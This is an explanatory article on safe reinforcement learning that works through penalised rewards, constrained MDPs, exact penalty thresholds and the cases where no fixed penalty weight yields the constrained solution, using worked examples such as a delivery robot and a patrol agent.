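# Learning to satisfy hard constraints from a reward signal alone

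## Hard constraints, costs and the penalised reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a warehouse floor, a simulated road or a conversation. At each step, it observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a single number, the reward, scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and is now usually a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

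Many tasks have hard constraints, which are requirements that no acceptable solution may violate, however good it is otherwise. For example, a delivery lorry must not carry more than its capacity, and a robot that works beside people must not hit them. The simplest way to train an agent to respect a hard constraint is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it violates the constraint, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Whether this works depends partly on how the agent turns rewards into behaviour.

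### How rewards change a policy

One attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an episode, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way is a trajectory. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward or penalty of 10 that arrives ten steps from now changes the return by only about 3.5. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training for language models usually sets γ to 1 because it optimises the whole answer rather than the individual pieces of text.

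A policy typically gives each available action a probability, and learning consists of shifting those probabilities. Policy-gradient methods do it with an update of this shape:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the parameters of the network. The factor on the right is the direction in which to nudge them so that action a becomes more probable in state s. The factor A, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. A positive advantage makes the action likelier next time, a negative one makes it rarer, and zero changes nothing. Subtracting the average leaves the expected update as it was and makes it less noisy. The update rests entirely on comparison, so an attempt that breaks a rule can still become likelier if the other attempts went worse.

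To compute an advantage, the learner needs an estimate of the average reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a well-known algorithm, trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for language models that uses fewer computing resources. GRPO samples many answers to the same question (64 in that paper) and uses their mean reward as the average. An answer's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

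Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call GRPO the workhorse of current training on tasks with an automatic checker. Some variants skip the division, which in the example would leave advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. It is not clear how much this matters. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they found no statistically significant difference between the versions at 7 billion.

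With or without the division, a group in which every attempt earns the same reward has zero advantages and leaves the policy unchanged. This happens often. Bay and Yearick show that if the policy succeeds with probability p, the chance that all attempts in a group of size G succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a task that the policy solves one time in twenty, this is true of about two-thirds of groups of eight. Likewise, if all eight attempts break a rule once each, the penalty lowers every reward and the mean by the same amount, so it does not affect the update.

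### Zero violations and a budget for violations

A penalty presupposes some record of when the agent broke the rule. The usual record is a cost, a second number that stands apart from the task reward. It is zero on a permitted step and positive on a violation. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

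maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where the designer chooses the limit d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.)

When d is above zero, the CMDP limits only the average cost. In Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, the customary limit is 25 per episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. They also measured this pattern in real learners. On one navigation task, policies trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, averaged a cost of 19, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

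A designer may want a budget for wear and tear or energy use, but a hard constraint permits no violations, so the budget d must be zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that the CMDP still works with d set to zero. Costs are never negative, so an episode without violations cannot offset one with them, and an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero.

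In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven ways to write a constraint. Some bound an expected cost, one bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and several must hold with probability one. Even for collisions, the limit is sometimes above zero. In *Lecture 10*, Poupart (2025) describes autonomous driving as minimising arrival time while keeping the probability of a collision below a chosen bound. When the limit is zero, the differences between these formulations disappear, because any violation with a positive probability breaks all of them.

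Wagner and colleagues apply the zero-violation requirement only to the finished policy. They assume that training happens in simulation or some other controlled setting, where violations do no harm. Learning from penalties more or less requires this assumption, because a learner that gets information about a rule only through its reward has to break the rule to discover it.

Feasibility means different things for solutions and for policies. A solution is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, such as keeping each lorry in a delivery plan within its capacity. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a language model to write out solutions to routing and scheduling problems, and they report its feasibility rate, the share of problems for which its solution is feasible. Under a hard constraint, a policy is feasible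 only if it produces infeasible trajectories with probability zero. A policy with a feasibility rate of 99% is therefore infeasible, even though nearly all its solutions are feasible.

Tests can easily miss the difference. A policy that violates the constraint in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test episodes without a violation. Under a budget, the mismatch is reversed. The policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred is feasible for a limit of 25, even though each of those ten episodes is unacceptable on its own.

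### Folding the cost into the reward

Penalisation removes the constraint as a separate object. At each step the learner receives the penalised reward

r − λc

where r is the task reward, c is the cost and λ is the penalty weight, the amount of task reward that one unit of violation cancels. Provided that rewards and costs share a discount factor, the learner is then maximising R(π) − λC(π). Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, keep two problems apart. In the constrained problem the aim is the best policy among those that never fail. In the penalised problem every policy is a candidate and failures merely lower the score. They ask when a solution to the penalised problem also solves the constrained one, and the answer depends on λ.

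Some designers instead add a bonus for each satisfied constraint. Jiang and colleagues give an answer a reward for quality and add a separate weighted bonus for each constraint it meets. For a single complete answer, this is equivalent to a penalty. A bonus of 2 for meeting a constraint equals a constant reward of 2 with a penalty of 2 for breaking it, and GRPO cancels the constant when it subtracts the group mean.

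The penalised reward does not include the limit d. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, think this is a serious fault. Raising d in a CMDP is a visible decision to tolerate more violations, whereas lowering λ can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. A model that should never give an unsafe answer could learn to give a few because doing so made it slightly more helpful, and the specification would not show that anyone had agreed to the trade-off.

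People use penalties anyway, mostly because they are convenient. Any existing algorithm for ordinary, unconstrained reinforcement learning accepts the new reward as it stands, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note. Ramirez and colleagues, for all their objections, grant that a fixed penalty introduces no extra variables to optimise and adds little to the computation per step. (A common refinement, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while it has room to spare.)

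The alternatives also require more knowledge than a penalty, which only requires recognising a violation once it has happened. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent picks one, and projection replaces a forbidden action with a nearby permitted one, so both need a way to compute which actions are permitted. Shields, which intervene when a policy proposes something unsafe, typically need an accurate model of the environment, according to Wagner and colleagues. Massiani and colleagues write that finding the safe sets of control theory usually takes extensive knowledge of the system or heavy computation.

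### A delivery robot

A constructed example shows the arithmetic. A delivery robot chooses once per episode whether to wait at the depot, take a permitted route, or cut through a forbidden zone. Cutting through the zone is quicker and so earns more reward, but entering it has a cost of 1. The robot is fully skilled, meaning it always completes the route it starts. The arithmetic is different for a robot that still crashes or gets lost.

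| Choice | Task reward | Cost | Penalised reward | With λ = 2 | With λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted route | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Forbidden zone | 10 | 1 | 10 − λ | 8 | 5 |

The hard constraint rules out the zone, so the best remaining choice is the permitted route. That route is also optimal under the penalised reward when 6 is greater than 10 − λ, so λ must be above 4, which is the reward the robot gains by breaking the rule. If λ is below 4, the optimal policy cuts through the zone in every episode. At exactly 4, the two routes tie. Any λ above 4 gives the same optimal policy, whether it is 5 or 5,000.

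If the designer instead set a budget of 0.1 on the expected cost, the best policy would cut through the zone in one episode out of ten and average 6.4.

The robot's optimal policy never enters the forbidden zone, but training can still increase violations for a while. Suppose that λ is 5, that the robot so far mostly waits, and that a GRPO learner draws a group of four attempts: two waits, one permitted route and one trip through the zone. The rewards are 0, 0, 6 and 5, with a mean of 2.75. The forbidden trip scores above the mean, so the update makes it more likely. In this group, it would score below the mean only if λ were above 8. Later, once the robot rarely waits, the mean lies between 5 and 6, so the forbidden trip scores below it and the learner shifts to the permitted route. It should eventually reach the optimal policy.

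On harder problems, current deep reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy, so a designer can specify the reward correctly and still get the wrong behaviour, as Roy and colleagues observe. Wagner and colleagues report that large penalties often lead in practice to over-cautious policies that complete little of the task. One could not predict this from the table, because waiting is never the best choice there at any λ. Anyone who sets a penalty therefore has to ask both which policy is optimal under the penalised reward and which policy the learner will reach.

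## How large a penalty must be to make violations unprofitable

Breaking the rule gained the delivery robot 4 units of reward, so any penalty above 4 removed the profit. The threshold is harder to find in most tasks, because they take many steps and an agent can commit itself to a violation long before it happens. Several seconds before an impact, a car that approaches a crossing too fast may already be unable to stop, yet it keeps earning reward for speed. The penalty has to outweigh everything gained on the way, and discounting shrinks the penalty because it arrives last. Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty is still enough in a broad class of problems, and they gave a formula for its size.

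### States from which failure is certain

The failure set contains the states that the agent must never enter, such as a collision. The viability kernel contains the states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. All other states are doomed, meaning that the agent will fail whatever it does, even if it has not failed yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. Neither has hit the pedestrian, but one is going too fast to stop in time, so it is outside the kernel. Designers can usually list the failures but seldom the doomed states, because these depend on the dynamics (here the speed, the brakes and the road).

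The time to failure is the number of steps a doomed agent has left before it fails. Some actions may delay failure, so let T be the longest time to failure from any doomed state under any policy.

The theorem assumes that T is finite, that failure ends the episode, and that the agent receives a penalty λ when it fails. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold p\* such that, for every λ above p\*, every policy that is optimal under the penalised reward never fails from any state in the kernel and achieves the highest return that any never-failing policy can. The penalty is therefore exact, meaning that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Massiani and colleagues call the resulting table of best achievable returns from each state a safe value function.

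### Why a finite penalty is enough

The proof compares the best doomed state with the worst safe one. A doomed agent earns at most r_max per step and pays λ after at most T steps, so the value of its position is no more than

r_max · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − λγᵀ

This bound falls without limit as λ grows. Inside the kernel, the agent can follow a policy that never fails and so never incurs the penalty. Its value there is at least some number v_min that does not depend on λ.

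Once λ is large enough that entering the best doomed state is worth less than staying in the worst safe one, leaving the kernel is always suboptimal, so an optimal policy never leaves. A policy that stays in the kernel incurs no penalty, so its penalised return equals its task return. The highest penalised return is therefore also the highest task return among safe policies. Raising λ further lowers only the values of states that the policy does not visit.

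Solving the inequality for λ gives the threshold:

p\* = [ r_max · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − v_min ] / γᵀ

Here r_max is the largest reward in any doomed state, r_out is the largest reward for an action that does not keep the agent in the kernel, and r_in is the smallest reward for an action that does.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst safe value is 0. With γ = 0.9 and T = 10, the two terms in the bracket are 6.86 and 1.11, which sum to 7.97. Dividing that sum by 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.349) gives about 23.

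| γ | T | Bracket | γᵀ | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.97 | 0.349 | about 23 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 11.06 | 0.00515 | about 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 41.11 | 0.605 | about 68 |

From the first row to the second, the bracketed term grows by less than half, but the threshold grows more than ninetyfold, almost entirely because of the division by γᵀ. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away is discounted to about 0.5% of its original size, so it must be about 200 times larger to have the same effect as an immediate one.

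Thomas and colleagues derive a similar bound for an agent that, once it fails, receives a penalty k at every step forever. Any k above (r_max − r_min)/γᵀ − r_max is large enough, where r_max and r_min are here the largest and smallest rewards in the whole task. For the three rows of the table, the total penalty at the moment of failure is about 19, 1,930 and 65, so the two ways of applying the penalty need penalties of about the same size.

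### What raises and lowers the threshold

Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the required penalty, as the table shows, but only up to a point. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, gains 1 unit per second while falling off the edge, and breaks when it lands. The fall takes one second and crossing the shelf takes five. If the robot's time horizon is a quarter of a second, the penalty must exceed 27. At two seconds, 4.3 is enough. At ten seconds, the threshold rises to 5.4 because a far-sighted agent also gives more weight to the losses on the shelf. Changing γ can also change which safe behaviour is best, so a designer cannot adjust it with only the penalty in mind.

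A smaller penalty is enough if it is applied earlier. If one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the one that comes first. In the second row of the table, if the agent is penalised on entering its first doomed state instead of up to 50 steps later, the division by γᵀ disappears and the threshold drops from 2,150 to about 11. If the episode also ends there, so that the agent collects no more reward, about 2.1 is enough. For the car, this means penalising a speed from which it can no longer stop. However, the designer has to know roughly where the doomed states begin, and penalising a safe state by mistake would rule out permitted behaviour.

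How large the penalty must be depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6, and tested three rewards under the same physics and failure conditions. When the only reward was 1 for resting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero worked. The second reward was given for every moment near the target altitude, whatever the satellite's velocity. A satellite passing through at a fatal speed collected this reward too, and the penalty had to be 111. The third reward, which subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster, needed a penalty of 136 because it made some safe states look bad.

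The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but it may be far larger than necessary. It combines the best reward in any doomed state, the longest time to failure and the worst safe state, even if no single decision involves all three. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and every doomed state with a reward leads to failure within two steps. Another doomed state takes 50 steps to lead to failure, but neither it nor the way into it gives any reward. A penalty of about 4.7 is enough here, since any penalty deters the agent from the slow, unrewarding route. The formula still gives 2,150 because T is 50.

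### What the theorem assumes

The agent must start inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraints indefinitely. From any state outside it, every policy eventually violates a constraint, and the penalty can affect only when that happens. If the discount factor γ is below 1, a later penalty reduces the return less, so the agent has a reason to delay the violation.

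The time to failure, T, must also have an upper limit, which excludes many smooth models in continuous time. A pencil balanced on its tip can take arbitrarily long to fall if it starts close enough to upright. Without a limit on T, the formula gives no finite threshold. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models often give the wrong time to failure even when they are good for control, and that a simulation with finitely many states always has a limit.

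For smooth dynamics, the known guarantees are weaker. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, study such systems with a penalty that grows with the distance outside the permitted region. They assume that at every point on the region's boundary some action pushes the system back inside. The best penalised value then converges to the constrained value as the penalty weight grows without bound. This convergence applies only to values, and they point out that at any finite weight the system's path can still leave the permitted region.

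The theorem also requires the learner to maximise the penalised return exactly. The proof treats each state's value as a separate number, but a neural network computes all the values from the same parameters, so adjusting one can change another. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough for neural network policies.

Many algorithms also maximise something slightly different from the penalised reward. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for randomness, scaled by a number called the temperature, so that the policy keeps trying different actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty is exact with this bonus, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. For the delivery robot at a temperature of 1, each choice has a probability proportional to e raised to its penalised reward. With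 λ = 5, which was enough without the bonus, the robot enters the forbidden zone in 27% of episodes. This falls to about 0.25% with λ = 10 and about one in ten million with λ = 20.

The remedy in the same paper is to deploy a policy that takes only the most probable action, as engineers often do. Above a finite penalty, that action is always safe. The delivery robot's most probable choice is the permitted route once λ exceeds 4. But raising the temperature gives the bonus more weight relative to the penalty, so the designer has to raise the penalty as well.

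Finally, the theorem is for deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and for a budget of zero violations. It does not carry over to non-zero budgets.

### When every policy carries some risk

Suppose that people sometimes step in front of the delivery robot at random, and that they may bump into it even when it is parked. No policy has a collision probability of zero, so the hard constraint has no solution. The penalised problem still has one, because the penalty now works as a price. If one policy earns g more than another in task reward and adds q to the probability of a violation, it is the better policy under the penalised reward whenever

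g > qλ

If a slow route earns 6 with a collision probability of 0.1%, and a fast one earns 7 with a probability of 1.1%, the fast route gains 1 unit and adds one percentage point of risk. It is therefore optimal for any collision penalty λ below 100. Raising λ to 1,000 would reverse the choice, but a gain of 1 unit would still outweigh the penalty for just under one extra collision per thousand episodes.

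A high enough price can still make the agent choose the least risky policy available. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, show this for tasks without discounting in which failure ends the episode. Let D be the longest expected duration of an episode, and let Δ be the smallest difference in failure probability between two policies, measured at the state where they differ most. They prove that a penalty larger than

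(r_max − r_min) · D/Δ

makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of failure. The formula follows the logic of the price. The numerator is roughly the most that any policy could gain in task reward, and Δ is the smallest extra risk that it could take to get it. If rewards span 1 unit, episodes last up to 20 steps and the smallest difference in risk is 1%, the penalty must exceed 2,000.

This result only works if Δ is the smallest nonzero difference, because two equally safe routes have a difference of zero. With continuous controls, the difference in risk between policies can be arbitrarily small, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty fails, but their four-state chain example seems to contradict this. For some settings of the chain's randomness, a penalty that left out D still produced the safest policy.

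The designer may not want to minimise risk regardless of how much reward is lost. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm optimality when no policy is fully safe, and suggest setting an explicit limit on risk in such cases.

### Exact and quadratic penalties

Whether a finite weight can be enough also depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose a lorry has a capacity of 10 tonnes and earns 1 unit of reward for each tonne it carries. If the penalty is λ times the overload, each tonne over the limit adds 1 to the reward and λ to the penalty, so any λ above 1 makes a load of exactly 10 tonnes optimal. If the penalty is β times the square of the overload, the best load is always 1/(2β) tonnes over the limit. The excess is 100 kilograms at β = 5 and 10 kilograms at β = 50, and it approaches zero only as β goes to infinity. The squared penalty is almost flat near the limit, so a small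 overload adds more reward than penalty, whereas the linear penalty rises at the full rate λ from the first gram.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a general theorem for kinked penalties. It applies to convex problems in which at least one solution satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which here means the reward gained per unit by which the limit is relaxed. For the lorry, the multiplier is 1. A quadratic penalty has no such threshold when the reward is still rising at the limit, because a small enough violation always adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

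The ordinary penalised reward, r − λc, applies a non-smooth penalty when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so a policy exceeds the budget by exactly its expected cost, and the penalty is λ times that cost. The convex theorem does not cover this case because it requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and no expected cost can be below zero. The proof by Massiani and colleagues does not require such a policy.

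A designer who squared the expected cost would lose exactness. If the delivery robot enters the forbidden zone in a fraction q of episodes and takes the permitted route in the rest, it gains 4q in task reward and pays βq². The best q is 2/β, which means one episode in ten at β = 20 and one in a hundred at β = 200. (Squaring the cost of each single step would change nothing here, since that cost is always 0 or 1.)

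Quadratic penalties remain popular because they are smooth, which suits gradient-based methods. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) builds its learning method on one and recommends the exact form for analyzing nonsmooth problems. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) combine a quadratic term with a Lagrange multiplier. The quadratic term quickly pushes a violating policy back and vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it does not have to enforce the constraint alone.

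### Tasks with a goal to reach

When a task consists of reaching a goal without breaking a rule on the way, the threshold can be much simpler. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, consider agents that must arrive at a target within a time limit, must not collide, and should use as little effort as possible. The reward is a bonus B for arriving, minus λ for a violation, minus m for each unit of effort. An episode ends on arrival, on a violation or when time runs out, and there is no discounting. The proof sorts policies into four classes:

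| Policy | Highest possible return |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rule and does not arrive | −λ |
| Obeys the rule but does not arrive | 0 |
| Arrives but breaks the rule | B − λ |
| Arrives and obeys the rule | B − m × effort |

If λ is greater than B, no policy in the first three classes can score above zero. Let τ be the most effort that some known rule-abiding policy ever needs to arrive. If m is less than B/τ, that policy scores above zero from every starting point. The optimum is therefore in the last class, where every policy receives the same B, so the best policy is the one that uses the least effort. The condition on m matters as much as the condition on λ, because if m is too large, arriving scores less than the zero a policy gets for staying still.

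The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the dynamics are free of noise and that some policy can satisfy all the constraints from every start. The designer must also estimate τ, which Ni and colleagues do by first solving two easier versions of the task. The reward must contain no guidance, such as points for getting closer to the target, so the learner receives the bonus only if it happens to reach the target. To address this, Ni and colleagues train in stages, beginning without the collision rule and then tightening it.

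A related theorem covers the version in which agents should arrive as early as possible, with a discount factor and an optional small guidance reward. Discounting makes a late penalty count for less than an early bonus, so λ must be greater than B times γ^(−(t_max − t_c)), where t_max is the time limit and t_c is the shortest possible arrival time if collisions are ignored. This factor also grows exponentially with time, but with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25 steps it is at most 1.29.

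Ni and colleagues tested these conditions on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without coming too close to each other. For the least-effort task they set B to 10, λ to 10.5 and m to 0.12. Three agents can make at most 75 moves in 25 steps, which would lower the score by 9, so even a successful episode with the most moves scored above zero. With a penalty ten times smaller, the agents collided more often. With a penalty of 105, they avoided collisions but made more moves than necessary. In the earliest-arrival task, raising the penalty from 12.5 to 125 also prevented collisions, but the agents took longer and failed to cover the landmarks more often. Both larger penalties met the theorems' conditions, so they had the same optimal policies as 10.5 and 12.5, but the learner did worse with them. The tests used only three random seeds.

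### Large penalties in training

The theorems permit any penalty above the threshold, but Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient one to work best in practice. A very large penalty can discourage exploration and make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that quantities of very different sizes must be computed together. *Viability of Future Actions* repeats the warning for learners that approximate values with a network. In the example with γ = 0.9 and T = 50, all task returns lie between 0 and 10, while the penalty is above 2,150. A 1% error in the network's estimate of the penalty would be more than twice the whole range of task returns.

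Large penalties also make the gradient noisier. If a policy violates the constraint in 1% of episodes, the penalty adds random variation to the return with a standard deviation of about a tenth of λ. This is 0.5 at λ = 5 and 50 at λ = 500, where a learner would have to average about 10,000 episodes to bring it down to 0.5. The added noise makes differences between permitted actions much harder to detect.

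Large penalties can slow learning even without a neural network. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent with a table of values to cross a small grid next to a lava pit, where a random action replaced one in four of the agent's choices. They tried penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones made learning take longer to converge.

In GRPO, a large penalty affects the update through the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the delivery robot makes eight attempts: three waits, four permitted routes and one trip through the forbidden zone. The advantages depend on λ as follows:

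| Choice | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1.28 | −1.00 | +0.37 |
| Permitted route | +0.84 | +1.00 | +0.39 |
| Forbidden zone | +0.49 | −1.00 | −2.65 |

The optimal policy is the same in each column. At λ = 5, the update reinforces the forbidden trip, as it did in the earlier group of four attempts. At λ = 10, it reinforces only the permitted route. At λ = 1,000, the single violation largely determines both the mean and the standard deviation, so the update reinforces waiting almost as much as delivering the parcel. Groups without a violation don't have this distortion, but until violations become rare, the learner gets little information about which of the permitted choices is better.

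## When no fixed weight gives the wanted solution

When the agent must never enter certain states, a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the wanted solution. Many requirements instead set a level, such as an average of at most 25 violations per episode, or at least a third of the day spent watching a particular gate. A designer can still multiply the constrained quantity by a fixed weight and combine it with the objective, but for some of these problems no weight singles out the right solution, even for a learner that optimises perfectly.

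### A problem with one variable

Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem that one can solve by hand. They adapted it from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova (2021), *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

where the limit ε lies between 0 and 1. Raising x lowers cos x, which is the aim, but it also raises sin x. The solution is therefore the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is about 0.52, where cos x is 0.87.

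A fixed penalty replaces this with the problem of minimising cos x + c sin x for some weight c. The second derivative of the sum is negative, so its graph is an arch, and the lowest point of an arch is always at one of its ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, which settles the outcome for every weight:

| Weight | Minimiser | cos x | sin x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c < 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 | Violates the constraint |
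| c = 1 | 0 and π/2 tie | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | One of the other two rows |
| c > 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Permitted, but the worst possible objective |

In a convex problem, the right weight would be the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the objective improves as the limit rises. Here the multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 for ε = 0.5. With that weight, the penalised objective is 0.58 at π/2, 1 at zero and 1.15 at arcsin ε, the solution to the constrained problem. Since 1.15 is the highest value in the whole range, minimising the penalised objective makes that solution the worst choice.

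### The shape of the trade-off curve

Each possible solution can be plotted as a point, with the objective on one axis and the limited quantity on the other. The points that no other solution beats on both form the trade-off curve. Solutions with the same penalised score lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. Minimising the penalised objective means sliding this line towards lower scores until it reaches the last position where it still touches the curve.

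If the curve bulges towards low scores, the line last touches it at a point between its ends. Changing the weight tilts the line and moves this point gradually, so a designer can reach any level by tuning the weight. The curve for cos x and sin x is a quarter circle that bulges the other way, so the last point of contact is always one of the two ends. Many real curves bulge towards low scores in some parts and away from them in others. Degrave and Korshunova warn that a small change in the weight can then make the solution jump from one part of the curve to another, and that the result can also depend on where training started.

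It is hard to know in advance which kind of curve a problem has. Degrave and Korshunova produced a well-behaved curve and a badly behaved one from the same two losses and the same optimiser, changing only the model. A loss that is convex in the model's output therefore does not guarantee a well-behaved curve, because the curve also depends on how the parameters determine the output. Ramirez and colleagues add that checking the curve near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

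The weighted sum fails because it penalises every value of sin x above zero, including those the constraint allows. One remedy is to penalise only the excess over the limit, by minimising cos x + c · max(0, sin x − ε). The best choice is then arcsin ε whenever c exceeds √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), which is about 1.73 for ε = 0.5.

A multiplier that changes during training can also work, but with plain updates, x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues damped the updates and reached arcsin ε at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damping is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on violations, which turns the top of the arch into a local minimum.

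In reinforcement learning, penalising only the excess is difficult when the limit applies to an average. Whether a policy exceeds an average of 25 violations depends on all its episodes together, so the excess cannot be measured at any single step. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express every goal of this kind. The problems they study include CMDPs.

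### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three states. An agent patrols two regions, R₁ and R₂, which connect through a hub, R₀. From the hub, it must move to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and, subject to that, as much time as possible at the hub.

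The two requirements take up two-thirds of the time, so the hub can have at most one-third. The agent reaches one-third if it tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available moves.

Now suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the hub, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. (A bonus for being in a region works like a penalty for being elsewhere.) The best policy depends on the larger of the two weights:

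- **Below 1.** The hub is the most rewarding place, so the agent returns there every other step. This leaves half of its time for two regions that need two-thirds.
- **Above 1.** The agent enters the region with the larger weight and stays there forever. If the weights are equal, it stays in whichever region it enters first. Either way, it neglects the other region.
- **Exactly 1.** If the other weight is lower, the agent loses reward by spending time in that region, so it avoids it. If both weights are 1, the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is, and every policy is optimal.

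Only the last pair of weights makes the coin-tossing policy optimal, but it also makes staying in R₁ forever optimal. All policies are equally good under this reward, so the agent can't learn anything from it.

### A small budget for risk

Massiani and colleagues found that the same problem arises when a designer tolerates a little risk. In their example, an agent in a safe state can stay there and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns a reward of 1 and always leads to failure. The reward and the failure come one step later, and the penalty p comes one step after that. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure must not exceed 0.01.

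If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its return and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best permitted θ is therefore 0.1. With a penalty, the return becomes

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the best θ is 1 and the agent always fails. If p is above 10, the best θ is 0 and the agent makes no use of the permitted risk. At p = 10 the return is zero for every θ, so the right policy ties with all the others. (This treats the choice as a single event. If the agent faced it at every step, the best θ would be 1/11, but the critical penalty would still be 10.)

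The critical penalty does not depend on the limit either. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.05 changes the best θ from 0.1 to 0.5, but p is still 10. The delivery robot's threshold is also 4 whatever the budget. At that weight, making one forbidden trip in ten, as a budget of 0.1 allows, earns no more reward than any other frequency.

### Why the best policy may need to randomise

An ordinary decision problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. CMDPs often have no such policy, because the budget may be too small for the agent to take a rewarding action every time but large enough to take it sometimes.

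The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates this with two states, left and right, and two scores. The agent maximises the first score and must keep the average of the second at or above zero. Only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 on both scores. An agent that starts on the left can stay and gain nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second.

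Suppose that 80% of episodes start on the left. If the agent always moves, the second score averages −0.6, which is not allowed. If it never moves, the first score averages only 0.2. If it moves one time in four, the first score averages 0.4 and the second averages exactly zero, which is allowed. If only half the episodes started on the left, it could move every time. The best action on the left therefore depends on how often episodes start elsewhere, which never happens in an unconstrained problem.

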